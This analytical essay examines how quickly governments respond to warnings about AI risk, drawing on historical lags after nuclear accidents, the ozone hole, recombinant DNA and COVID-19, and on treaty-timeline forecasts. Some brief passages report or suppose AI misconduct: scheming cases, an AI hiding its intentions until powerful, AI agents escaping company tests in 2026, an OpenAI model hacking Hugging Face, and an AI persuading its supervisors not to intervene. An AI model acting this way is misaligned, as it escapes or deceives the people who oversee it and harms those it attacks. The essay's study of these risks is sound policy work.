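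In 2019 Rohin Shah said he would be very surprised if an AI caused extinction through deception and nobody had seen deception in weaker systems first. Researchers have now seen some, and developers routinely test for it, but they don't agree on what it means. In a December 2025 interview, posted on LessWrong as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, said that most of the reported cases of scheming did not look much like a competent AI pursuing ambitious goals of its own. In some, he said, the model might just have been playing an evil AI from a science fiction novel. Yudkowsky and Soares count similar behaviour as a warning that the world has already ignored. This disagreement suggests that evidence can build up for years without becoming compelling, even to experts.

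Shah still expects to see many of the problems in advance, but he acknowledges that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it is powerful enough to succeed. Methods developed on weak systems would then have to work on strong ones the first time. He takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because they are not yet capable enough to pose the problems that first worried him.

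He also puts little trust in companies' promises. A company can later back out of a published safety commitment, he says, citing Anthropic's removal of much of the strong wording from its safety policy. He approves of that change, though, because the best precautions keep changing as research advances. He would prefer outside auditors with good access to the companies, but is unsure whether present politics allows it. Without auditors, his case depends on developers continuing to judge well when nobody can make them.

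### A danger to the people in charge

As mentioned earlier, *The Real AI* argues that politicians will treat runaway AI like the threat of war because it could kill them too. This argument relies less on public pressure. *The Real AI* also argues that pessimists use the wrong *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. On this view, the obstacle is that leaders are not paying attention or have been misled, and both can be fixed.

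If this is right, the argument could hold even if takeoff were fairly quick. Consumer protection tends to follow years of complaints and lawsuits, but a government that fears an attack can act in days, and only a few senior officials have to be convinced.

However, those few people still have to be convinced. A reader of the post replied that most people's beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens, though he thought a vivid fictional scenario might have the same effect as a real disaster. In May 2026, Dean Ball and a co-author, who had guided AI policy under presidents of different parties, wrote in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* that AI posed immediate risks to national security and that "Washington lacks urgency". Well-placed people were making the security argument, but the government was not acting as if it faced a war. The article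 is some evidence that the danger had not moved leaders enough by then, but it was written before AI agents broke out of company tests that summer and doesn't show how leaders responded afterward.

Even leaders who see AI as a matter of war may not slow its development. Ball and his co-author also describe the United States as competing with authoritarian powers for control of AI's future, which gives it reason to hurry. *The Real AI* notes that after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details, yet both went on building bombs. A rogue AI would threaten every government, but leaders may well prepare first for a rival's AI, which is a more familiar kind of threat.

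### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason, which is that they doubt AI will change the world faster than institutions can respond. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from building products with them, deciding to use those products, and spreading their use through society. Different factors limit the speed of each step. Electric motors, for example, did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

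In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis that did well in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that is missing when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the illness. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it was too dangerous to let them learn from crashes. Regulators enforce much of this caution and can add to it when something goes wrong. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, they introduced new automatic halts to trading.

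On this view, society tests AI while adopting it. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would stop using it long before they put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as a similar engineering problem, to be handled during development and use. They say it would undermine their case if people adopted AI so rapidly that regulators could not step in until it was too late. In April 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential work. They admit that regulators have been slow with social media, where tracing a harm to a product is usually much harder than telling whether a fault in a car caused a crash.

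Their argument covers only dangers that spread through adoption. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through any slow organisational change. For such cases they rely on *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which can be built by, for instance, helping hospitals and power grids find their own software flaws before attackers do. They call the US government's record on this "underwhelming". Slow adoption also gave no protection against the AI agents that escaped from company tests in 2026, because the harm came during testing, before any customer had adopted them. This is a difficulty for their argument that risks arise mainly from deployment.

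Slow adoption may also delay the response. Barnett expects rules to tighten as AI takes a larger place in people's lives. Slow adoption protects people from sudden change, but if AI's abilities grow quickly in the meantime, voters will see little of what it can do or how fast it is improving. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (September 2026), called AI "a rounding error in everyday life". Many people had brought up the incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, he wrote, but they didn't know what to make of it.

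### Fast progress and ordinary adoption

By 2026 AI's abilities had advanced much further than its effects. In a note on Substack, Narayanan observed that many companies and teams had reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code. A year earlier, people had hoped or feared that this would make software engineers obsolete, but companies still needed them and were releasing software only moderately faster. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), accepted that AI's economic effects so far looked normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he relied on average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In November Lee Vinsel went further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), writing that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

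These facts support slow diffusion but provide little evidence about takeoff. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), by Kapoor and colleagues, compares the normal-technology view with a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo's group, in which progress is very fast. It finds that the two sides agree on much of the near term, including that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does. Both sides expected ordinary adoption in 2026, so it can't count for much against either.

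Other predictions separate the two views better. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that both predictions have already failed or soon will. This matters for the societal response because Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people will stay in control rests partly on such limits. An AI that is much better than people at persuasion could, for example, persuade the people supervising it not to intervene.

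Narayanan and Kapoor have also qualified their position. In 2025 they rejected a fast takeoff and saw no need to look beyond the slower future they described. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called their framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. He doesn't think automating more tasks will cause such a discontinuity, because people would still do the hard-to-define work between tasks, which he believes keeps them in control. But he thinks a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break that control, and that regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. In November, he and Kapoor announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*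 (2026), which lists the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects on which society needs evidence. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but their optimism now depends on whether recursive self-improvement happens, which they treat as an open question.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose that some measure of AI's ability doubles every $d$ months, and that a rule takes effect $L$ months after the evidence that prompted it. By then the newest systems are

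$$2^{L/d}$$

times as able as the ones lawmakers studied. With a lag of three years, the factor is 8 if ability doubles every year and 512 if it doubles every four months. Barnett's picture of rules that tighten in step with AI is plausible in the first case. In the second, lawmakers would always be regulating systems that nobody used any more, unless the rules adjusted automatically, as Grace's proposal to tie them to test results would. A slow takeoff is not enough by itself, however. If AI systems hide what they would do with more power, people can have years of warning time and few warnings.

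### Prompt but badly aimed

Barnett worried more that governments would rush into poor rules than that they would do nothing. For example, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, when the internet was still new, with strong support from both parties. The act penalised people whose copying was lawful and may have discouraged cryptography research around the world. Some critics think it also made computer systems less secure while doing little to stop piracy.

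Kapoor and Narayanan describe similar mistakes. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Both cases ended fairly well because there was time to correct the errors, but a government that misjudges its first serious AI rules may have less time.

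People also disagree about how society should respond to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available rather than confined to a few licensed developers, so that defenders can use it and no small group controls it. But they acknowledge that open release could lead to an uncontrolled superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. A licensing law would be the right kind of response if Yudkowsky is right, but harmful if Narayanan and Kapoor are. They doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work.

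Some measures make sense on either view, including transparency rules for developers, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. As of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on these. They blame vetoes and procedures that have built up over decades, which make it tempting for presidents to act alone. They warn that if governments keep neglecting such measures, they may later have to take drastic steps that cost more and protect people less.

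## What past dangers suggest about speed

Pessimists about the response to AI risk often cite gain-of-function research, and optimists nuclear weapons. Single examples like these show how governments can behave, but not how long they usually take to act. To estimate that, a forecaster has to measure the time between warning and action across several past dangers.

### From past cases to a forecast

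The forecaster starts by choosing a step of response, such as a binding rule, and a reference class of past dangers. For each danger $i$, they find the date of the warning, $W_i$, and the date of the step, $S_i$. The lag is

$$L_i = S_i - W_i.$$

The median of these lags is a first guess at $L$ for AI. The forecaster can raise or lower it to account for how AI differs from the older dangers. If the result is four years and the warning came in 2026, the rule should arrive around 2030. Whether that is soon enough depends on $N$, the date after which the rule no longer helps.

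Some dangers have never led to the chosen step, so they have no $S_i$. Leaving them out makes governments look faster than they are. A careful forecaster includes them and treats each lag as unknown but longer than the time that has passed so far.

### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators thought it was closed and cut back the emergency cooling water, and the reactor partly melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, people nearby received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, but about 140,000 people left the area. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

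The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, took nearly 17 months after the accident to adopt its final rule on emergency planning, although writers often describe the American reforms as almost immediate. The work did begin quickly. The NRC's *Task III.A.2* records that the regulator started to reconsider its emergency planning in June 1979 and published a proposal in December. It adopted the final rule on 19 August 1980. The rule took effect that November, according to a letter from Cutchin, a lawyer for the NRC's staff. The industry was faster, and by the end of 1979 it had set up its own body to inspect plants.

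No treaty followed. Little radiation had escaped, and the United States could correct the faults by itself. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear safety and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, began offering safety reviews, but only to governments that asked for them.

Chernobyl was different because the fallout crossed borders. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 IAEA overview, describes how experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions within five weeks. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires countries to give early warning of an accident, and the other sets out how they should help each other.

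Countries agreed on these conventions faster than on any other treaty in the usual examples, but the conventions required little. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), a country has to report an accident only if the radiation is likely to cross a border and affect another country's safety. Delegates put off proposals to lower that threshold. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay in reporting Chernobyl on a failure to realise how far the contamination would spread, and under the new rule a government that made the same mistake could give the same excuse.

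Five months after Chernobyl, countries adopted a duty to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident, but neither convention adopted then made reactors safer. Countries did not adopt a convention with general obligations to run plants safely until 1994, eight years after the accident. The IAEA traces that convention to a conference in September 1991.

The March 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Conventions on warning, assistance and safety already existed, which left less for a new treaty to do. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* quotes John Ahearne, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said it took several years of analysis after two earlier accidents to work out what could have prevented them. If he is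 right, rules written very soon after an accident will tend to cover reporting and emergency aid, because nobody yet knows enough to write rules about prevention.

### Warnings before the harm

People worried about AI want governments to act before a disaster, so the most relevant cases may be those where scientists raised the alarm first. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the chemical industry resisted broader limits for years. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs worldwide.

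Much of the work was done before anyone reported the ozone hole. The United Nations Environment Programme had spent years bringing governments together. The chemical company DuPont came to support a treaty once it had substitutes it could sell. Even the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, pushed for a strong agreement, partly because the evidence had convinced Secretary of State George Shultz.

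Genetic engineers took precautions even though no one had seen any harm from their work. In 1971 Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. Two years later, scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued rules based on this approach in June 1976.

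Scientists' concerns about recombinant DNA led to rules in three years, which is encouraging, but the circumstances were favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. The NIH could enforce its rules by withdrawing grants, a threat that would not worry a large AI company. Congress considered extending the rules to private firms but never did.

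### The slow cases

Governments noticed the danger of nuclear weapons quickly but took a long time to agree on limits. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret and alerted politicians to the danger. Katja Grace, who studied the case, found that his success was limited or ambiguous. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed her study and 42 other works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of these, Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as an opening in which leaders seriously considered plans that would normally have looked naive. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

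The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. Rising hostility between the two countries, secrecy and domestic politics also contributed to its failure. The first treaty to limit nuclear testing came in August 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, followed in 1968. One study that Hatz reviews argues that the 1968 treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and stood to gain from preventing others from getting the weapons.

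Pandemics also show how uneven a response can be. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments revised the international health regulations within two years. After Ebola in 2014, experts called for better preparation, but no new binding agreement followed. COVID-19 led to lockdowns within months, but members of the World Health Organization (WHO) did not agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty until December 2021. They adopted it in May 2025 without the United States. The treaty gives nobody direct power to enforce it and left the sharing of dangerous pathogens for later talks. A disaster may even make people less willing to accept protection. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that about half of Americans came out of the pandemic not wanting vaccines.

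The table gives national rules first and worldwide treaties second, counting the lag to the date when governments adopted them.

| Danger | Warning | First official step | Binding rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, August 1945 | UN commission, January 1946 | US Atomic Energy Act, August 1946; test ban treaty, August 1963 | 1 year; 18 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' conference, June 1973 | NIH advisory committee, October 1974 | NIH rules for research it funds, June 1976 | 3 years |
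| Ozone layer | Hypothesis, June 1974 | UN plan for research, March 1977 | US ban on most CFC spray cans, 1978; Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 4 years; 13 years |
| Three Mile Island | Accident, March 1979 | Presidential commission, April 1979 | US emergency planning rule, August 1980; no treaty | 17 months; none |
| Chernobyl | Explosion, April 1986 | IAEA board meeting, May 1986 | Warning and assistance conventions, September 1986 | 5 months |
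| Fukushima | Accident, March 2011 | IAEA conference, June 2011 | Japanese safety standards, July 2013; no new worldwide treaty | 28 months; none |
| COVID-19 | Outbreak in Wuhan, December 2019 | WHO declares an emergency, January 2020 | National lockdowns, by March 2020; Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 3 months; 5 years |

The national rules have a median lag of about two years. The treaties took from five months to 18 years, and some dangers never led to one. Some of the rules did little to reduce the danger. The Atomic Energy Act, for instance, put American bomb-making under civilian control but did not stop it.

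### Why the lags vary so much

Political scientists often explain this unevenness with a framework that John Kingdon set out in 1984. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes its three largely independent "streams": problems that compete for politicians' attention, proposals that experts and officials have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood. Occasionally the three come together in a *policy window*, a short period in which a large change can pass. *Policy entrepreneurs*, people who invest time and money in a cause, help such changes pass by persuading politicians that their proposal solves the problem currently getting attention.

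The ozone hole fits Kingdon's account well. It made the problem urgent when substitutes were nearly ready and the White House was willing to act. In his view, a response lag is mostly waiting time, so an issue can stall for a decade and then move in months. A forecaster who treats the 13 years between the ozone hypothesis and the Montreal Protocol as steady progress will misjudge both the slow and fast periods.

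But the framework is more useful for explaining windows than for predicting them, since it is easy to find a window that explains a law after it has passed. Kingdon developed the framework to explain how issues reach the political agenda, and other researchers later extended it to cover how laws are passed and carried out. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that people who apply it often define or measure its main concepts inconsistently.

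*Looking through a policy window* points out that researchers have also seldom applied the framework to technology. Hemesath (2025) argues in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that the framework deals with ambiguity, where people interpret the same facts differently, but neglects cases where nobody knows the facts. With AI, people interpret many of the known facts differently, and many other facts are unknown.

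### Five conditions for an international agreement

One comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, made with AI in mind, turns Kingdon's idea into something closer to a checklist. It suggests that a warning shot is much more likely to produce an international agreement if five conditions hold:

- An existing institution has the expertise and the standing to bring governments together.
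- Nobody can seriously dispute what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests point the same way.
- Someone has a workable solution ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions, at least for the modest conventions that followed. Three Mile Island did not meet the condition of cross-border harm. COVID-19 did enormous harm in every country and the WHO already existed, but governments disagreed about where the virus came from and put their own citizens first when vaccines were scarce.

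AI in 2026 does not fully meet any of the five. No worldwide AI body combines technical staff with access to rival governments, as the IAEA does. Many people have proposed an "IAEA for AI", but Hatz finds that most studies of the idea stress its limits, because software is harder to monitor than uranium and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

Investigators can sometimes trace an accident to AI, as they could when an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in 2026. It would be much harder to establish AI's part in a financial crash. The harm from AI accidents has also stayed too narrow to make governments feel that they share a problem. *On using crises to shift political will for AI*, a 2026 post, argues that when one AI company's agent hacks another AI company, the public thinks it "sounds like their problem".

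Politics is the biggest obstacle to a treaty. The White House has cited the need to beat China as a reason to avoid regulation, and China has little reason to accept limits that would preserve an American lead. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, draws this lesson from the Baruch Plan.

Solutions are further along. Governments could copy how nuclear power and aviation handle incident reports, and could make developers' own safety plans legally binding. A treaty to limit dangerous AI development would need a way to catch cheating. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, thinks inspectors could manage this by focusing on chips, if governments develop the methods in advance.

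A quick treaty on AI would therefore probably resemble the ones after Chernobyl, and require countries to report serious incidents and perhaps promise to help. National laws need fewer of the five conditions, as the American response to Three Mile Island shows. But the checklist is based on a handful of cases, and with five conditions to choose from, it is easy to find one that explains any particular failure.

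### COVID-19 as a rehearsal for slow takeoff

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asked whether governments would use the extra time that a slow takeoff gives them. She used Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. People usually expect the extra time to let institutions learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that institutions had all three opportunities during COVID-19 and that most wasted them.

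Governments had learned from SARS, but those lessons didn't apply well to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still comparing it to flu. Dismissing the danger seemed more prudent than calling for early action, which looked like panic. Krakovna expected the same with AI, and concluded that without better institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

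Matthew Barnett replied that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff because the virus had appeared suddenly. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna answered that the scramble of 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, but that the years of poor preparation before it resembled a slow one. She also doubted that familiarity would make people worry. If every home had a robot, she wrote, some people would take the risk more seriously, and others would say their own robot wasn't trying to take over the world.

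Rohin Shah noted that most institutions had acted on COVID-19 within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the important decisions took years. He also thought people could hope to prevent dangerous AI altogether, which they couldn't with pandemics. At first he also argued that COVID-19 had posed many new problems. Another reader objected that governments had failed at familiar problems, and Shah accepted that novelty didn't explain the failure.

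He remained fairly hopeful about coordination. He thought that even if aligning AI turned out to be impossible, the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff would be below 80%, and probably below 50%, because people could agree not to build it. Wei Dai was more pessimistic, because he expected AI risk to become a partisan issue and thought a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct a response.

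Krakovna seems right to distinguish governments' emergency response to COVID from their preparation for a pandemic. Once people were dying, governments took drastic measures within weeks, but they had done little to prepare in the 17 years after SARS. Until an AI disaster kills many people, the situation with AI is more like those 17 years. The two months that Shah cites are therefore weak evidence of how soon governments will act on early warnings.

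In a later review of her post, Krakovna added evidence on both sides. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", and several countries banned travel after the Omicron variant was already spreading at home. There was still no major new effort to ban gain-of-function research. Soares had based his case against warning shots on that failure. But Krakovna thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Practice with smaller AI disasters might help in the same way, at least if later ones resemble them.

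### Famous cases and ordinary ones

People remember Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because governments responded to them. Two other collections of examples have the same bias. Each starts with well-known responses and works back to the events behind them, so it leaves out accidents that led to nothing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, which led to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank banking law. Both responses took about two years. Another post, *Warning shots* on the EA Forum, cites the Soviet satellite Sputnik, after which Congress passed a large education act in less than a year.

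A fairer test would include every event of a given kind. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, came close with floods, storms and other natural disasters. They took 85 countries' ratings of their own disaster policies on 22 activities, from early warning to public education, and compared the averages for 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. Then they checked whether policy had improved more in countries where disasters had been unusually frequent or severe compared with the country's long-term norm.

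About three quarters of the countries reported improvement, but the link between disasters and improvement was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered far worse disasters than usual, yet Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan almost none. The data are limited because governments graded themselves and the study covers only eight years. A new kind of accident might also shock people more than a flood, which is familiar. Still, the result is a good reason to expect a typical AI incident to have less effect than the famous cases suggest.

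### When the clock starts

The measured lag can depend even more on the starting date than on the choice of cases. The ozone lag is 13 years if counted from the hypothesis, but only 28 months if counted from the report of the hole. The test ban treaty came 18 years after Hiroshima but ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

A small calculation of how long a worldwide treaty took shows the effect. It uses the table's six dangers other than recombinant DNA. The second row counts from the ozone hole for ozone and from the Cuban missile crisis for nuclear weapons.

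| Start of the clock | Median, only dangers that led to a treaty | Median, including dangers that did not |
|---|---|---|
| First warning in the table | 9 years | 16 years |
| Later shock | 1½ years | 4 years |

A forecaster could honestly report any of these four numbers. Even Chernobyl's five months depend on when one starts counting. Watanabe notes that the IAEA had had a plan for helping countries after accidents since 1959, and had published guidelines on emergency assistance and accident reporting in 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union had helped draft the reporting guidelines. When journalists asked what difference the new convention would have made, the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, said that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". The five months cover only the time it took to turn guidelines into an obligation, after decades of preparation.

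AI has no agreed starting date either. It could be the researchers' warnings of the 2010s, the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or the escapes of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* observes that ChatGPT's release opened a policy window before most large-scale harms had appeared. With a four-year lag, a treaty would already be due if the start was 2022, but not until 2030 if it was 2026. The sensible starting point for a forecast is the kind of event the forecaster is waiting for, and the same rule should apply to every past case.

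### Which past dangers resemble AI?

The remaining dispute is over which past dangers to compare AI to. *Warning shots* by *The Real AI* prefers nuclear weapons because AI threatens politicians themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) instead draws on tobacco and oil companies, which misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do. It defends such comparisons as a normal tool of policy research, but adds that AI companies may not have the same motives or follow the same path. A forecaster who compared AI to tobacco would expect decades of delay, while one who compared it to aviation would expect a new regulator within a few years of a serious accident.

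The most important question is whether people will be able to learn from AI accidents. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that nuclear safety improved through accidents and near misses, while people who fear AI catastrophe often describe it as final. One could reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, much like those near misses. The paper leaves the question open. If the pessimists are right, response times measured from a full-scale disaster are useless for the worst case, because nobody would be left in a position to respond. The useful precedents would then be the few cases in which people acted on a partial or theoretical warning.

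Hatz is less concerned about the differences between AI and nuclear technology. A comparison can suggest concepts, warn against plans that won't work, or make bold proposals respectable, even if the two are not very similar. This is a good reason to study the Baruch Plan, but none of these uses gives an estimate of how long a response will take. Such an estimate needs cases that are alike in the ways that affect speed, and several scholars Hatz reviews warn that nuclear history is a single case, with no way to see how it might have gone otherwise.

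## Forecasts built from estimated steps

A lag taken from past dangers gives one number for the whole wait between a warning and a response. A forecaster can also split the wait into steps, estimate each one and combine the results. Suppose the response is an international agreement that limits dangerous AI training. Once leaders are alarmed, governments have to negotiate the agreement, bring it into force and send inspectors. If these steps take $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ years, the agreement comes in time if

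$$W + L_1 + L_2 + L_3 < N,$$

where $W$ is again the date of the warning that leaders heed, and $N$ the date after which the agreement no longer helps. Two reports from 2023 tried to fill in these numbers, and the second relied heavily on the first.

### Four years to an agreement

Oliver Guest, who proposed the term "risk awareness moment", wrote the first report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He imagined an agreement between the United States and China called CHARTS, short for Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards. It would forbid companies and governments to train systems likely to be both powerful and misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Nobody can measure this in advance, so the rules would use rough indicators, such as the amount of computation used in training. The two countries would check on each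 other through visits to data centres and mechanisms built into AI chips, and would try to keep these chips away from countries outside the agreement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a more recent MIRI proposal, also calls for a coalition led by the United States and China, but it would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Research is harder to inspect than a data centre, so Guest's estimates are probably too optimistic for an agreement of this kind.

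Guest was 90% confident that even the narrower agreement would need a risk awareness moment, in which policy elites in at least one of the two countries became much more worried. He was 60% confident that the public in one of them would have to be alarmed too. One worried government might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

He then supposed that elites and the public in both countries had become alarmed, and that at least ten people were working full time to promote the agreement. In that case he gave a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle informally on what they wanted. If they did, he gave a 70% chance that they would start serious talks with China, meaning talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or a point of no return came first. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 42%, which he rounded to 40%. He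 estimated both by introspection because he could find no good data on how often proposed agreements get made.

He had better data on how long agreements take, and averaged five overlapping groups of them.

| Past agreements | Weight | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
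| Nuclear inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, but it falls to 3.3 years without the inspection agreements. For those agreements, Guest counted from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its inspection agreement took effect. For the other groups, he counted from the start of talks, or from the first written proposal, until signature.

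Guest settled on about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight. He mainly expected frightened leaders to hurry, though he noted they might also stall while learning which safety measures worked best. He made smaller adjustments in both directions, for example shortening the estimate because language models might help negotiators find compromises and lengthening it because AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons.

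He also gave a 70% chance that the agreement would be fully in force or "informally mostly followed" within six months of signature. He thought governments scared enough to sign would want the protection quickly, and might even start complying during the talks to show good faith. He expected a longer delay if the two sides refused to move without rigorous verification and the verification was complicated to set up. That seems quite likely for rivals with little trust in each other.

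Guest did not estimate the time between the risk awareness moment and the point of no return, so he could not say whether four years was soon enough.

### Awareness in 2026, inspections in 2031

In a report later in 2023, the Bristol AI Safety Centre estimated a 44% chance that American policy elites were already having a risk awareness moment. As supporting evidence, it cited the fears that heads of AI companies had voiced to the Senate and the public warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It also noted, as evidence against, that there was too little political will for measures as extreme as CHARTS. This last point deserves more weight than the report seems to give it, because a risk awareness moment is defined as the point when extreme measures become possible.

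The report's summary gives 54% for China, but its main text gives 57%, with a range of 45 to 68%. The intended figure is probably 57%, because it is in the middle of that range, as the report's other estimates of this kind are in theirs. The difference doesn't affect anything later in the report.

The report also gives a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026, and it is unclear how this fits with the 44%. If 60% is the total, the report expected surprisingly little to change in three years. If it applies only to the case in which the moment had not yet come, the total is

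$$0.44 + 0.56 \times 0.60 \approx 0.78.$$

The Bristol report uses Guest's estimate of how long the negotiations would take because Guest had studied the matter more closely than the report's author, whose own guess would have been one to two years. The first inspections would come about six months after a verification body was set up, and full oversight would take six to twelve months. The table starts from a risk awareness moment in mid-2026 and allows six months each for entry into force and first inspections.

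| Length of negotiations | Signature | In force | First inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's four years | Mid-2030 | End of 2030 | Mid-2031 |
| Bristol's own one to two years | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | End of 2027 to end of 2028 | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |

Guest's full range of two to eight years would put the first inspections anywhere from mid-2029 to mid-2035.

The six months allowed for entry into force may be the weakest number in the sum. The Bristol report describes Guest's 70% as a chance of legal force, but he also counted informal compliance. The report cites the Chemical Weapons Convention to show that inspectors can start work soon after a treaty takes effect. That is true, but the convention took more than four years to take effect, from its signing in January 1993 to April 1997. With the same delay, an AI agreement signed in mid-2030 would have its first inspections in 2035.

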